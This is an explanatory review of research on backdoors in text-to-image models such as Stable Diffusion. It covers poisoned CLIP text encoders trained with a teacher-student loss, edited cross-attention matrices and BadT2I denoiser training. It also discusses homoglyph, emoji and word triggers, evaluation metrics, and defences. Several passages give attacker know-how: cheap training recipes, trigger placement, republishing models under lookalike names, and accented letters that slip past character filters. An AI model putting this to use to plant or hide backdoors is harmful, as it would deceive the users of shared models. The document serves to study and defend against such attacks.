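# Backdoors triggered by prompt words in text-to-image models: poisoned text encoders and edited cross-attention

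## How a prompt steers an image and where a trigger can be planted

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Anyone with the model's files can alter them so that a chosen signal in the prompt makes the model draw something the user did not ask for, while other prompts seem to work as before. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The signal, which may be a character, a word or a phrase, is the trigger, and what the model draws in response is the target. In an example from *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a dog on a bench and gets a bird on a bench because one letter of the prompt is a Cyrillic о instead of a Latin o.

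Many of these backdoors sit in the conditioning path, which connects the prompt to the denoiser, the network that makes an image out of noise. A tokenizer splits the prompt into pieces, a text encoder turns the pieces into vectors, and cross-attention layers pass the vectors to the denoiser. Researchers have mostly studied the attacks on versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights anyone can download.

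### From five words to a picture

For the prompt "a photo of a cat", the tokenizer lowercases the text and looks up each piece in a fixed list of about 49,000 tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Each of the five words in this prompt is one token. As *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) explains for the almost identical "a photo of a dog", the tokenizer also adds a start marker and an end marker and uses a fixed length of 77. The words and markers take up seven positions, and padding fills the other seventy.

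The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One network turns images into vectors, and the other does the same for captions. Training adjusts both until the vectors of a matching image and caption point in similar directions and those of a mismatched pair do not. Stable Diffusion uses the caption network. For each token, this encoder looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The 77 sums then go through a transformer, a stack of layers in which the positions exchange information.

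In that exchange, each position in CLIP's text encoder draws only on itself and on earlier positions. An odd character in the middle of a prompt can therefore change the vector at its own position and every vector after it, including those of the end marker and the padding. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) counts the padding in the sequence of embeddings that Stable Diffusion uses. CLIP needs only the end marker's vector to compare a caption with an image, but Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors. Together they form a 77 by 768 block of numbers, which is the embedding of the prompt, written c below.

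The denoiser starts from random noise. It works on a compressed version of the image, a grid of 64 by 64 places with four numbers at each, which is 48 times smaller than the finished picture of 512 by 512 pixels. At every step it estimates how much of the grid is noise, and a scheduler removes some of it. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a walk-through in runnable code, uses 30 such steps, after which a decoder expands the grid into pixels. The denoiser makes each estimate twice, once with c and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, and combines them:

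estimate = estimate(empty) + 7.5 × (estimate(c) − estimate(empty))

Users can change the factor of 7.5. It amplifies any difference the prompt makes, including one caused by a trigger.

### Cross-attention

How do the vectors in c influence a grid of noise? Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, added cross-attention layers to the denoiser for this purpose. If z stands for the denoiser's internal description of the noisy image, each of these layers computes

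Q = W_q z,  K = W_k c,  V = W_v c

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The W's are matrices of learned weights. For each location in the noisy image, the layer computes a query, which is a row of Q. For each of the 77 token positions, it computes a key and a value, which are rows of K and V. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives 77 numbers that measure how well the location matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps these numbers in a moderate range. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at that location is the weighted average of the 77 values.

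If the token "cat" receives a weight of 0.6 where an ear is forming, its value makes up 60% of what the layer contributes there. The key determines where in the picture a token has influence, and the value is what it contributes. Each cross-attention layer has its own W_k and W_v, and uses the same matrices at every denoising step.

In Stable Diffusion 1.x the prompt affects the image only through its embeddings, c. In the code that Calvin University walks through, the denoiser receives the noisy grid, the step number and these embeddings. Two prompts with the same c will therefore produce the same picture from the same starting noise, however different their wording. Since c acts only through the keys W_k c and the values W_v c, two prompts that yield the same keys and values in every layer will also produce the same picture, even if their embeddings differ.

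This largely explains why the attacks require few resources. An attacker who wants a triggered prompt to produce a zebra doesn't need to teach the model about zebras, because the model can already draw them. The attacker only has to give the triggered prompt the embedding, or the keys and values, of a prompt about a zebra. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) makes the related claim that small disturbances in the link between words and image regions can spread through the whole generation process. The paper states this as background and doesn't measure it, but the formula makes it plausible because every layer uses the same c at every step.

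### Three places for an implant

The text encoder is the most exposed part, mainly because of how people share software. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and denoiser together in their experiments. Stable Diffusion's developers instead trained the denoiser to work with a CLIP encoder that they left unchanged, which CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes as "fixed, pretrained". The two are still stored separately. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the public repository of the model, has a folder each for the tokenizer, text encoder, denoiser and image decoder, and it stores the encoder's weights as a single 492 MB file. Calvin University's code instead loads the encoder from OpenAI and the denoiser from CompVis, and the two work together. Any other encoder file that gives nearly the same vectors for ordinary prompts would also work.

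*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) was the first paper to exploit this, using an encoder that gives triggered prompts the embedding of a target prompt. This kind of attack changes the encoder's roughly 123 million parameters and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Every system that loads the encoder also gets the backdoor, including image search engines, which use CLIP too. Comparing the encoder with OpenAI's original file would show that the weights had changed, but many harmless customised encoders would also differ from the original.

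An attacker can change fewer parameters by editing only the key and value matrices, W_k and W_v. These hold about 19.2 million parameters, 2.2% of the denoiser, according to *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), whose attack recalculates only these matrices. The text encoder still produces the same embedding c as a clean encoder, so inspecting it reveals nothing. The trigger takes effect one stage later, when W_k and W_v project its embedding to the target's keys and values.

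An attacker can also train the trigger into the whole denoiser, all 860 million parameters of it, using pictures of the target. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) names BadT2I as an early attack of this type on large models. This case overlaps with the previous one, because training the whole denoiser also changes its key and value matrices, but the two differ in method and therefore in the data and time they require. Newer generators run several text encoders side by side (three in Stable Diffusion 3, four in HiDream-I1), so an attacker has to find out which of them matter.

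### Who plants the trigger and who types it

Nearly all of this research assumes an attacker who republishes a model. Most people can't train a model from scratch because it takes too much computing power. Stable Diffusion v1 took 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, according to CompVis. Individuals and small companies therefore download finished models from sharing sites such as Hugging Face. The attacker downloads one, plants a backdoor and uploads the result under a name that could be mistaken for the original. Wang and colleagues give the example of an account called "runwaym1", which ends in the digit 1 instead of the letter l in the genuine name.

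Such an attacker can read and change the weights before publication but cannot control the model afterwards. Struppek and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who needs only the clean encoder and a modest collection of ordinary prompts, and knows nothing about the victim's system or the data OpenAI used to train the encoder. They add that people who build on CLIP's encoder usually leave its weights unchanged, so the backdoor does not have to survive further training. The attacker wants prompts with the trigger to produce the target and prompts without it to produce images as good as before, since a model that produces poor images will raise suspicion or go unused.

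A poisoned model may give users violent or sexual images they did not ask for. Wang and colleagues also describe a slower route to harm, in which the prompt "stop sign" produces speed limit signs and someone trains a traffic sign recognition system on the images without checking them. Both papers base their case on how people obtain models, and neither reports a poisoned copy in circulation, so the threat is plausible but its frequency is unknown.

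A backdoor also needs its trigger to appear in the prompt. Some attacks require somebody to slip it in, while others rely on users typing it themselves.

Homoglyphs belong to the former group. They are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin o (U+006F), the Cyrillic о (U+043E) and the Greek ο (U+03BF). "Photo" spelled with a Cyrillic о looks the same to a reader, but the tokenizer has no entry for it and splits it into different pieces, which a poisoned encoder can react to. *BlackMirror* (2026) lists the more noticeable triggers "phôto", whose accent an attentive reader could spot, and "[V]", which is in plain view but easy to mistake for a technical marker.

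People rarely type a Cyrillic о into an English prompt by accident, so ordinary testing is unlikely to set the backdoor off, but the attacker needs a way to get the character into the victim's prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest a malicious version of the online tools that improve prompts by swapping words or adding keywords. Chen and colleagues point to the habit of copying prompts from strangers. Attackers who write the prompt themselves gain little from the backdoor because they could simply ask for the target, except perhaps on a service that screens prompts for forbidden words. Struppek and colleagues concede that a filter for non-Latin characters could block homoglyphs, but note that it would probably miss emojis or acronyms.

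When a trigger consists of ordinary words, the attacker doesn't need to get it into a victim's prompt, because users will type it themselves. The default trigger of Wang and colleagues is "beautiful cat", a phrase that many people will eventually use and that character filters won't catch. But the attacker can't control who activates the backdoor, and someone testing the model might do so. The attack is also technically difficult because "beautiful" and "cat" must each keep their meaning when used alone, or the damage will show up in many innocent prompts. Which kind of trigger is more dangerous depends on whether the attacker is targeting a particular person or anyone who uses the model.

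### Measuring a backdoor

Papers on these backdoors repeatedly use four metrics. One measures whether the trigger works, two measure whether the model still works without it, and the CLIP score is used for both.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts whose image shows the target. Researchers usually check for the target with a classifier or a model that answers questions about images. Wang and colleagues chose a zebra as the target, generated 1,000 images from "a photo of a" followed by the trigger, and used an image classifier to count the zebras. The rate depends on the checking model and the prompts, and a single short template poorly represents what people write. ASR also doesn't measure whether the image still follows the rest of the prompt, or whether the target appears without the trigger. Chen and colleagues distinguish backdoors that replace the whole prompt,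 an object, a style or an action, and an object classifier is little help with the last two. Struppek and colleagues didn't use a success rate because they considered a poisoned image model's behavior more a matter of quality than of success or failure. They measured how close triggered prompts and their images come to the target.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A standard network turns every image into a vector, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) vectors:

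FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and lower FID values are better. Researchers compute FID on prompts without triggers, often 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO collection of photographs. Because the formula uses only the statistics of the whole set, shuffling the images among the prompts would leave FID unchanged. Rare failures have little effect on it. A good value also doesn't show that a model is clean, since FID improved when Struppek and colleagues put more and more backdoors into one encoder, up to 32 of them. Values from different papers are not comparable either. The unaltered model scores 17.05 in Struppek's study and 16.16 in that of Wang and colleagues, who used a later version of Stable Diffusion and their own sample of captions, and this gap is larger than many of the effects being studied.

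The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two, usually multiplied by 100. With clean prompts, it measures whether the model still draws what the user asks for. With triggered prompts, researchers compare the image with a description of the target, and a high score means the attack succeeded. The formula in *EvilEdit* gives the triggered prompt as the text in this second case, but the unaltered model scored 9.98, against 26.33 on ordinary prompts, which makes sense only if the text was the target description. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), these encoders link words to visual attributes well but do worse on tests of language understanding than encoders built for language alone. The score is therefore probably a fair guide to whether an image contains a zebra, but a worse guide to which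 animal is chasing which. The evaluator also has to use a clean copy of CLIP, as Struppek and colleagues did, because a poisoned encoder would encode the prompts being tested incorrectly.

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, and gives zero for identical ones. Backdoor studies use it to compare the images that the clean and altered models generate from the same untriggered prompt and the same starting noise. This catches changes that FID averages away. After the edit by Wang and colleagues, FID had moved by only 0.13, but LPIPS was 0.16, so the individual pictures had changed. They were not necessarily worse, since a different cat of equal quality also counts as a difference. LPIPS also requires the original model. A researcher has it, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious copy under a false name may not know which original to compare it with.

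## 2021–2022: from biased characters to a poisoned text encoder

Before Stable Diffusion existed, researchers had put backdoors into CLIP, but not into its text encoder, the half that image generators use. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, exploited the fact that models like CLIP learn from captioned images scraped from the internet, which nobody reviews. An attacker can post captioned images online and wait for someone to collect them. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) credits them with the first backdoor of this kind in CLIP.

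Their trigger was a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels. They pasted it into the corner of many different images and paired each image with a caption that named the target, such as a basketball. With 300 of these pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, a public collection of web images, the trained model mistook a picture with the patch for the target about half the time. They estimated that poisoning CLIP's training set at the rates required by earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers would have meant altering a million images.

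Training on pairs can bring an image and its caption together by moving either one's vector, which is a problem for an attacker who needs a particular one to move. Carlini and Terzis wanted to move the image's vector, so they used varied captions to make it simpler for training to move the patched images than to move every caption. An attack on an image generator like Stable Diffusion, which uses only CLIP's text encoder, would have to move the captions' vectors instead. Carlini and Terzis say they confirmed that the text encoder can be attacked, but they give no results.

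The experiments took roughly 10,000 GPU hours, or about 100 hours per model, to train 32 models at each of three poisoning rates. Struppek and colleagues later spoke of "hundreds of GPU hours per model", and OpenAI's own training set was more than a hundred times larger than the one used in these experiments. An attacker who only plants the data leaves the training to the victim, but one who wants to publish a finished model with a backdoor has to do the training themselves.

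### One foreign letter in an unaltered model

The other precursor required no tampering with the model. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) tested what Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that also uses CLIP, draw when a single letter in the prompt is replaced with a lookalike from another script. For "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 drew cities in various styles. When a Greek capital alpha replaced the A, it drew traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens.

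In that example the foreign letter is in an article, which contributes almost nothing to the picture. A foreign letter in the name of an object can make the object disappear. Given the prompt "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic В in "Ben", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the tower.

To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion, Struppek and colleagues wrote thirty prompts with a gap in them, such as "A small # town". They generated ten images per prompt with a homoglyph in the gap and ten with the gap closed. A separate version of CLIP then compared all of them with a prompt that spells the culture out, in this case "A small Greek town". If S is the similarity between image and text, the measure is

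Relative Bias = average of (S with homoglyph − S without) / S without

A value of 50% would mean that images made with the homoglyph were 1.5 times as similar to the explicitly Greek prompt as images made without it. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, while the Korean and African letters strongly affected people. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker but noticeable effect.

They traced the cause to the text encoder. When they subtracted the vector of a Latin o from that of a Korean lookalike and added the difference to the embedding of an English prompt with no Korean characters, the pictures took on Korean features. The encoder also placed the letters of all five scripts they tested near words for the matching culture, such as Greek letters near "Athens" and "Crete", with effect sizes between 1.07 and 1.86 standard deviations. A version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages showed no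 significant effect. The association probably arises because a mostly English training set contains Greek letters mainly where the subject is Greek.

The bias can fade in long prompts, and an explicit attribute such as blond hair can suppress it. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the bias was mostly weaker, and almost gone for the Cyrillic letter, but the Korean one seemed to have a stronger effect than before.

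These results make homoglyphs attractive triggers for an attacker. The encoder already distinguishes a Cyrillic о from a Latin o, so the attacker only has to change the effect of that difference. A victim could also attribute a mildly odd picture to the encoder's natural bias rather than to an attack.

### How the tokenizer splits a word with a Cyrillic о

The encoder can distinguish the letters only if the tokenizer preserves the difference, and not every tokenizer does. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, which copies OpenAI's code, shows that CLIP's tokenizer starts from bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. It then merges neighbouring bytes into longer pieces, following a fixed list, and common words end up as single tokens. In the examples in *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, "magnificent" is one token and "magnificently" is two.

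A Latin o is the single byte 6F. A Cyrillic о is two bytes, D0 and BE, and a Greek ο is CE and BF. Suppose somebody types "photo" with a Cyrillic о in the middle:

- With Latin letters only, the bytes for p, h, o, t and o merge all the way into the token "photo".
- With the Cyrillic letter, the sequence is p, h, D0, BE, t, o. The merges that build "photo" no longer apply, because the o they need is missing.
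- What remains is probably "ph", the foreign letter and "to". The foreign letter counts as one token or two, depending on whether the list contains a merge for its bytes.

The word then takes up three or four positions instead of one. This shifts everything after it, and the encoder looks up vectors that it almost never uses for English text. An attacker only needs the split to be the same every time.

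Language models of the BERT family handle lookalike letters differently. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used these letters as triggers and found that the tokenizer replaced the altered piece with a general marker for unknown text. The marker then triggers the backdoor, and because all unknown pieces share it, the backdoor cannot distinguish a Cyrillic letter from a Greek one. CLIP's tokenizer instead splits foreign words into known pieces, as a user reported in *Urgent! Weird behavior of CLIPTokenizer when encoding out of vocabulary /non-English text*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. The user had hoped to find non-English sentences by counting unknown tokens. Because each lookalike keeps its own bytes in CLIP, an attacker can give each one its own target.

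### A frozen teacher and a trainable student

The same group released *Rickrolling the Artist* in November 2022, two months after the homoglyph study. The paper is named after the internet prank of tricking people into opening a Rick Astley video, and one of its targets is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing".

The attacker makes two copies of the clean text encoder. One, the teacher, stays frozen, and the other, the student, is trained to become the poisoned encoder. The teacher can calculate the correct embeddings for any text, so nobody has to supply them. Training doesn't need images either. Struppek and colleagues used captions from the LAION-Aesthetics dataset and found that captions from MS-COCO worked just as well.

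Training minimises the sum of two losses. In the formulas below, E is the teacher, Ẽ is the student, t is the trigger, v ⊕ t is the caption v with the trigger inserted, and y is the text describing the target. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which is −1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

Backdoor loss = average over captions v of d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

Utility loss = average over captions w of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

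Total loss = utility loss + β × backdoor loss

The backdoor loss pulls the student's embedding of a triggered caption towards the teacher's embedding of the target. The utility loss keeps the student's embeddings of ordinary captions close to the teacher's. The weight β balances the two losses and was 0.1 in most experiments. Struppek and colleagues found it helpful to use different captions for the two losses at each step.

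Suppose the caption is "A boat on a lake", the trigger is a Cyrillic о, and the target is "A white teapot", one of the targets in the study. For the backdoor loss, the training program replaces every Latin o in the caption with the trigger, which gives "A bоat оn a lake". The student encodes this text and the teacher encodes "A white teapot". The student starts as a clean encoder, so its embedding still roughly represents a boat and has little in common with the teapot embedding. Training then adjusts the student's weights to increase this similarity. In the tests, the average similarity between triggered prompts and their targets was 0.22 for the clean encoder and 0.89 after 100 training steps.

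For the utility loss, both encoders receive the caption without the trigger, though in practice it would be another caption from the same collection. The two embeddings start out identical, so their similarity is 1 and any change to the student can only lower it. After training, the average similarity was 0.98. If these test averages stand in for the losses, the total goes from −1 − 0.1 × 0.22 = −1.022 to −0.98 − 0.1 × 0.89 = −1.069. After weighting, similarity drops by 0.02 on ordinary captions and rises by about 0.07 on triggered ones, so the total loss falls.

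In this version, the target-prompt attack, the teacher is given "A white teapot" whatever the caption says, so the student learns to ignore the rest of the prompt and the whole image changes.

The target-attribute attack changes only part of the image. The program swaps a single letter, chosen at random, for the trigger, and the teacher receives the same caption with the affected word replaced by the attribute. If the trigger is a Cyrillic а and the attribute is "black and white photo", the student might encode "A boat on а lake", with the Cyrillic letter as the second article, while the teacher encodes "A boat on black and white photo lake". The teacher's caption is clumsy, but an image generator can still process it. Both captions contain the boat and the lake, so these stay in the picture and only the style changes. Because the word containing the trigger loses its meaning, the attacker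 does best to put the trigger in a word the picture doesn't need. Struppek and colleagues appended extra keywords for this purpose. They trained these backdoors for 200 steps instead of 100, perhaps because the teacher's text is different for every caption.

### What a backdoor cost and what it changed

All the image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and replaced only its text encoder with the poisoned one. In the standard setting, each training step used 128 ordinary captions and 32 triggered ones, for a total of 16,000 captions over 100 steps. With 64 triggered captions per step, training one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a V100, a graphics processor from 2017. Carlini and Terzis trained each of their models for about 100 hours on the same type of processor, several thousand times as long. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they trained whole models from scratch, while Struppek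 and colleagues only had to adjust a finished one. Starting from a finished model is also what makes the attack feasible for an individual.

To test each backdoor, Struppek and colleagues put one trigger character into each of 100 MS-COCO captions, generated images and measured how well they matched the target prompt. The average CLIP score was 30.79, compared with 15.69 for an encoder trained in the same way but with β set to zero, so that it contained no backdoor. The clean model scored 30.31 when given the target prompts directly. A triggered prompt therefore produces the target about as well as asking for it does. The attack's slightly higher score means little, because it covers five targets and the clean model's score covers 35. The average also doesn't show how many individual images failed, and the study gives no success rate that would.

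Struppek and colleagues also adapted the z-score from Carlini and Terzis, which measures whether inputs that share only the trigger end up with similar embeddings. In Carlini and Terzis's study, two unrelated images had a typical similarity of 0.1, and two images with the trigger patch had 0.78, a gap of about five standard deviations. For the poisoned text encoder the z-score was 102, against 0.39 for the clean one. The two studies' scores are not comparable, because Struppek and colleagues divide the gap by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.5 counts as 5 in the usual units and as 50 in theirs.

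For ordinary prompts they report FID and a classification test. In the latter, the poisoned text encoder produces embeddings for the names of 1,000 kinds of object, CLIP's clean image encoder does the same for photographs from the ImageNet-V2 collection, and each photograph gets the name with the closest embedding. The clean pair is right 69.82% of the time. The results depend on β:

| Training of the encoder | Similarity to target, with trigger | Similarity to clean encoder, without trigger | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
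|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% |
| β = 0 (no backdoor) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 | 69.29% |
| β = 0.1 (standard) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.03% |
| β = 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16.39 | 65.77% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.75% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21% |

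At the standard setting, the poisoned encoder's FID is half a point worse than the clean encoder's, and its accuracy is about half a point lower. The encoder retrained without a backdoor shows the same small losses, so they seem to come from retraining itself. Neither figure would help anyone tell a poisoned encoder from one fine-tuned for an innocent reason.

Without the utility loss (bottom row), the encoder matches the target almost perfectly but loses nearly everything else it had learned. FID is best at β = 5, even better than for the clean model, so checking only FID would miss the four-point drop in accuracy and the clear shift in the embeddings of ordinary prompts. Later studies found side effects on clean prompts that such averages miss.

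The choice of β makes little difference between 0.05 and 1. Using more triggered captions raised the z-score until it levelled off at a total of about 3,200 captions. Other distance functions gave similar results, though mean absolute error did slightly worse. An attacker therefore doesn't need much skill in tuning, which may matter more in practice than the 100 seconds.

Struppek and colleagues also trained up to 32 backdoors into a single encoder, each with its own trigger character and a target drawn from a list of 35. As they added backdoors with target prompts, the z-score and the similarity to the targets declined, and ImageNet accuracy fell slightly. Almost nothing changed when the targets were attributes. This makes sense because a target attribute preserves most of the caption's meaning and so requires a smaller change. Even with all 32 backdoors, the images still showed the intended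 targets.

They then moved this encoder, unmodified, into a search engine for the LAION-5B image collection. They searched 32 times for "A boat on a lake, oil painting", each time replacing one letter with a different lookalike character, and got back pictures close to the 32 targets. The experiment confirms that the backdoor still works when the encoder is used in a system that doesn't generate images. It also shows how finely CLIP distinguishes characters that look almost the same to a reader.

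### Characters, emoji and words as triggers

The measured results all concern homoglyphs. Struppek and colleagues repeated the standard attack with a Greek, a Korean and an Armenian lookalike for the letter o. FID stayed between 17.52 and 17.61, and the CLIP score with the target was 30.9 for each. The three triggers worked about equally well even though the clean encoder's natural bias differs a good deal from script to script, so training apparently overrides whatever the character meant before.

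The study reports only sample images for emoji triggers. One encoder held five backdoors, each triggered by a different emoji at the end of the prompt, and the samples show the five targets. An emoji is visible, but people do use emoji in text, and few would suspect one of changing the picture completely. However, emoji also carry meaning. In the homoglyph study, adding one to "A photo of a person" changed the images that an unmodified DALL-E 2 generated. A user who types the trigger emoji for its meaning will therefore set off the backdoor by accident, which is unlikely with a Cyrillic о.

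Rare strings such as "cf" lie between characters and words. They have little meaning in an image prompt, so an attacker can use one as a trigger without damaging ordinary prompts. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) argues that defence systems and human readers notice such strings easily, and favours homoglyphs or familiar words and phrases such as "McDonald" and "teddy bear". That argument is about how much a trigger stands out in a prompt. *Rickrolling the Artist* did not test "cf", so its figures can't show whether rare strings work better or worse than letters as triggers in the encoder.

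*Rickrolling the Artist* shows ordinary words as triggers for the target-attribute attack, again only in sample images. In one example, the trigger is "male" and the target is "male" plus another attribute, so prompts containing the word still produce a man, but always one with that attribute. In another, politicians' names produce images of other politicians or celebrities. Backdoors like the first are probably the hardest for users to notice, because each picture is a plausible answer to the prompt and users would have to compare many pictures to see the pattern.

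Words are harder than characters to train as triggers. A Cyrillic о rarely occurs in English captions, so the utility loss barely affects it. But many captions contain the word "male", and each time one appears in the ordinary set, the utility loss pulls the student back to the old meaning while the backdoor loss pulls it to the new one. The attacker can remove such captions from the ordinary set, but then nothing protects the word's normal use. With "male" this does little harm, since the target keeps the old meaning and adds to it. Replacing a common word's meaning with something unrelated would damage every prompt that uses the word, and users would notice.

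*BadNL* (2020), an earlier study of backdoors in text classifiers, used invisible triggers made of zero-width control characters. The tokenizer replaced the affected word with the marker for unknown text, much as with homoglyphs in BERT. *Rickrolling the Artist* cites *BadNL* but doesn't test invisible characters.

### Why filtering foreign characters is not enough

A filter that rejects every prompt containing a Cyrillic о, which can trigger a backdoor, would be easy to run and would stop the attack in the form that Struppek and colleagues measured most thoroughly. They object that it would probably miss emoji and acronyms, which is convincing but incomplete. A filter that also blocks emoji is easy to write, but no character filter can block "male" or a politician's name.

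Of the 17 lookalikes they list for the letter o, ten are Latin letters with accents or other marks, such as ô, õ and ŏ. A filter for non-Latin characters would let these through. A stricter filter that allows only the 26 plain letters would catch them, but it would also reject "café" and "São Paulo". Accented letters are easier to see than a Cyrillic о, so an attacker who uses them loses some secrecy.

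In the homoglyph study, Struppek and colleagues consider a script detector that would block prompts containing lookalike characters or warn the user, and a table that maps each lookalike back to its Latin letter. They point out that such measures generally shut out non-Latin input, so people could no longer name things from their own language that have no Latin spelling. A warning seems the best option because it interferes least with people who use those characters intentionally. But it only helps if somebody has added it, and a person running a downloaded model at home may have no filter at all.

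*Rickrolling the Artist* offers little on other defences. Removing a concept from a generator's training images would prevent a backdoor from making it draw that concept, but filtering data on that scale is difficult. Most existing backdoor detectors were for image classifiers, and it was unclear whether those for language models would work on text-to-image models. Struppek and colleagues expected monitoring the activity inside the network to be promising, but left it for future work.

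### Where the attack failed

Struppek and colleagues report that the target-prompt attack sometimes leaves parts of the original prompt's content in the image, especially if the trigger is in an extra keyword at the end. In some cases, they had to swap more than one letter to remove those parts. To compare trigger positions, they used the prompt "A man sitting at a table, artstation" twice with the same encoder, once with the trigger in "at" and once in "artstation".

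They don't explain the failure, but a likely reason is that information in CLIP's text encoder flows only from earlier positions to later ones. A trigger in the last word therefore cannot change the vectors for "man", "sitting" and "table", and the utility loss keeps those as they were. The denoiser then receives the old prompt in the first few positions and the target in the rest, including the long run of padding, and the image usually follows the target. The table above fits this account, because similarity to the target comes close to 1 only without the utility loss, when training can also change the early positions. An attacker who can choose where the trigger goes would therefore do better to put it near the beginning, and a defender might look for prompts whose embedding changes subject partway through.

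The target-attribute attack sometimes fails to change the appearance of subjects with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities. Presumably, a famous name is associated with so many similar pictures that one added attribute has little influence.

When target prompts were long and detailed, the triggered embeddings were clearly less similar to the target's than with short prompts, which Struppek and colleagues attribute to the finer detail. The images still followed the target, and their CLIP scores were even higher than with short prompts. The encoder evidently doesn't need to match the target's embedding exactly, because the denoiser produces much the same image from a close one.

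The study covers only one text encoder and one generator. Struppek and colleagues expected other systems to be just as vulnerable because most use similar pre-trained encoders, but they had no evidence of this in 2022. Other researchers have since applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3.

### Using the method to make an encoder forget

The target attribute can also be an empty string. If the trigger is an unwanted word, the student encoder then learns to process prompts as though that word were missing. Struppek and colleagues used this to make the encoder ignore words connected with nudity, and the sample images for prompts with those words no longer contained nudity. They suggest doing the same for violence, propaganda or the names of particular people.

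The technique removes words, but the denoiser can still draw what they stood for. Struppek and colleagues note that a phrase such as "taking a shower" may still produce nudity because it implies nudity without mentioning it. The procedure is therefore considerably more dependable as an attack, which needs only one working trigger, than as a safety measure, which requires anticipating every such phrase.

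Unlearning works better for homoglyphs, where the list of characters to unlearn is short and exact. In the homoglyph study, Struppek and colleagues trained a student encoder so that its embedding of a prompt with a lookalike letter matched the teacher's embedding of the same prompt in Latin letters. They trained on five homoglyphs at once for 500 steps, with each step using 128 ordinary captions and 128 altered ones per homoglyph. Almost all of the cultural bias disappeared, though some remained for the African letter, and FID rose from 17.05 to 17.22.

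This might also remove a backdoor triggered by one of the five letters. The teacher encodes only plain Latin text, and a poisoned encoder behaves normally on such text, so a user could use the suspicious encoder itself as the teacher and would not need the original. Struppek and colleagues tested the procedure only on a clean encoder, and it would not affect triggers that are emoji, words or lookalikes missing from the list.

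## 2023: trigger words trained into the image network

A poisoned text encoder can only pass embeddings to the denoiser, so its target has to be something the denoiser can already draw. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack that leaves the text encoder clean and instead trains the denoiser to react to the trigger. Putting a trigger in front of a prompt already changes the clean encoder's embeddings somewhat, and the denoiser learns to produce the attacker's target in response to that change.

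The attacker has to control the training, because the full method changes the loss function as well as the data. Planting bad data in someone else's collection would not be enough, despite the words "data poisoning" in the paper's title. Zhai and colleagues have in mind a company that trains models for its customers, or somebody who publishes a finished model for others to customise.

### A patch, an object or a style

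BadT2I has three kinds of target. The pixel backdoor puts a fixed picture of 128 by 128 pixels in the upper left corner of whatever the user asked for. Zhai and colleagues tried a landscape, the letter M and a smiling face drawn in lines. To build a training pair, the attacker takes any captioned image, pastes in the patch and adds the trigger to the caption. The rest is ordinary training, in which the denoiser sees the picture with noise added and has to estimate the noise. If D is the denoiser in training and D₀ is a frozen clean copy, the losses are

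Backdoor loss = average of ‖D(noisy patched image, triggered caption) − noise‖²

Regularization loss = average of ‖D(noisy image, caption) − D₀(noisy image, caption)‖²

Total loss = λ × backdoor loss + (1 − λ) × regularization loss

with λ = 0.5. The regularization loss keeps the denoiser close to its clean copy on ordinary captions, much as the utility loss did for the poisoned encoder. In a test with the pixel backdoor, models trained this way had better FID and reproduced the patch more accurately than models trained on a plain mixture of clean and poisoned pairs.

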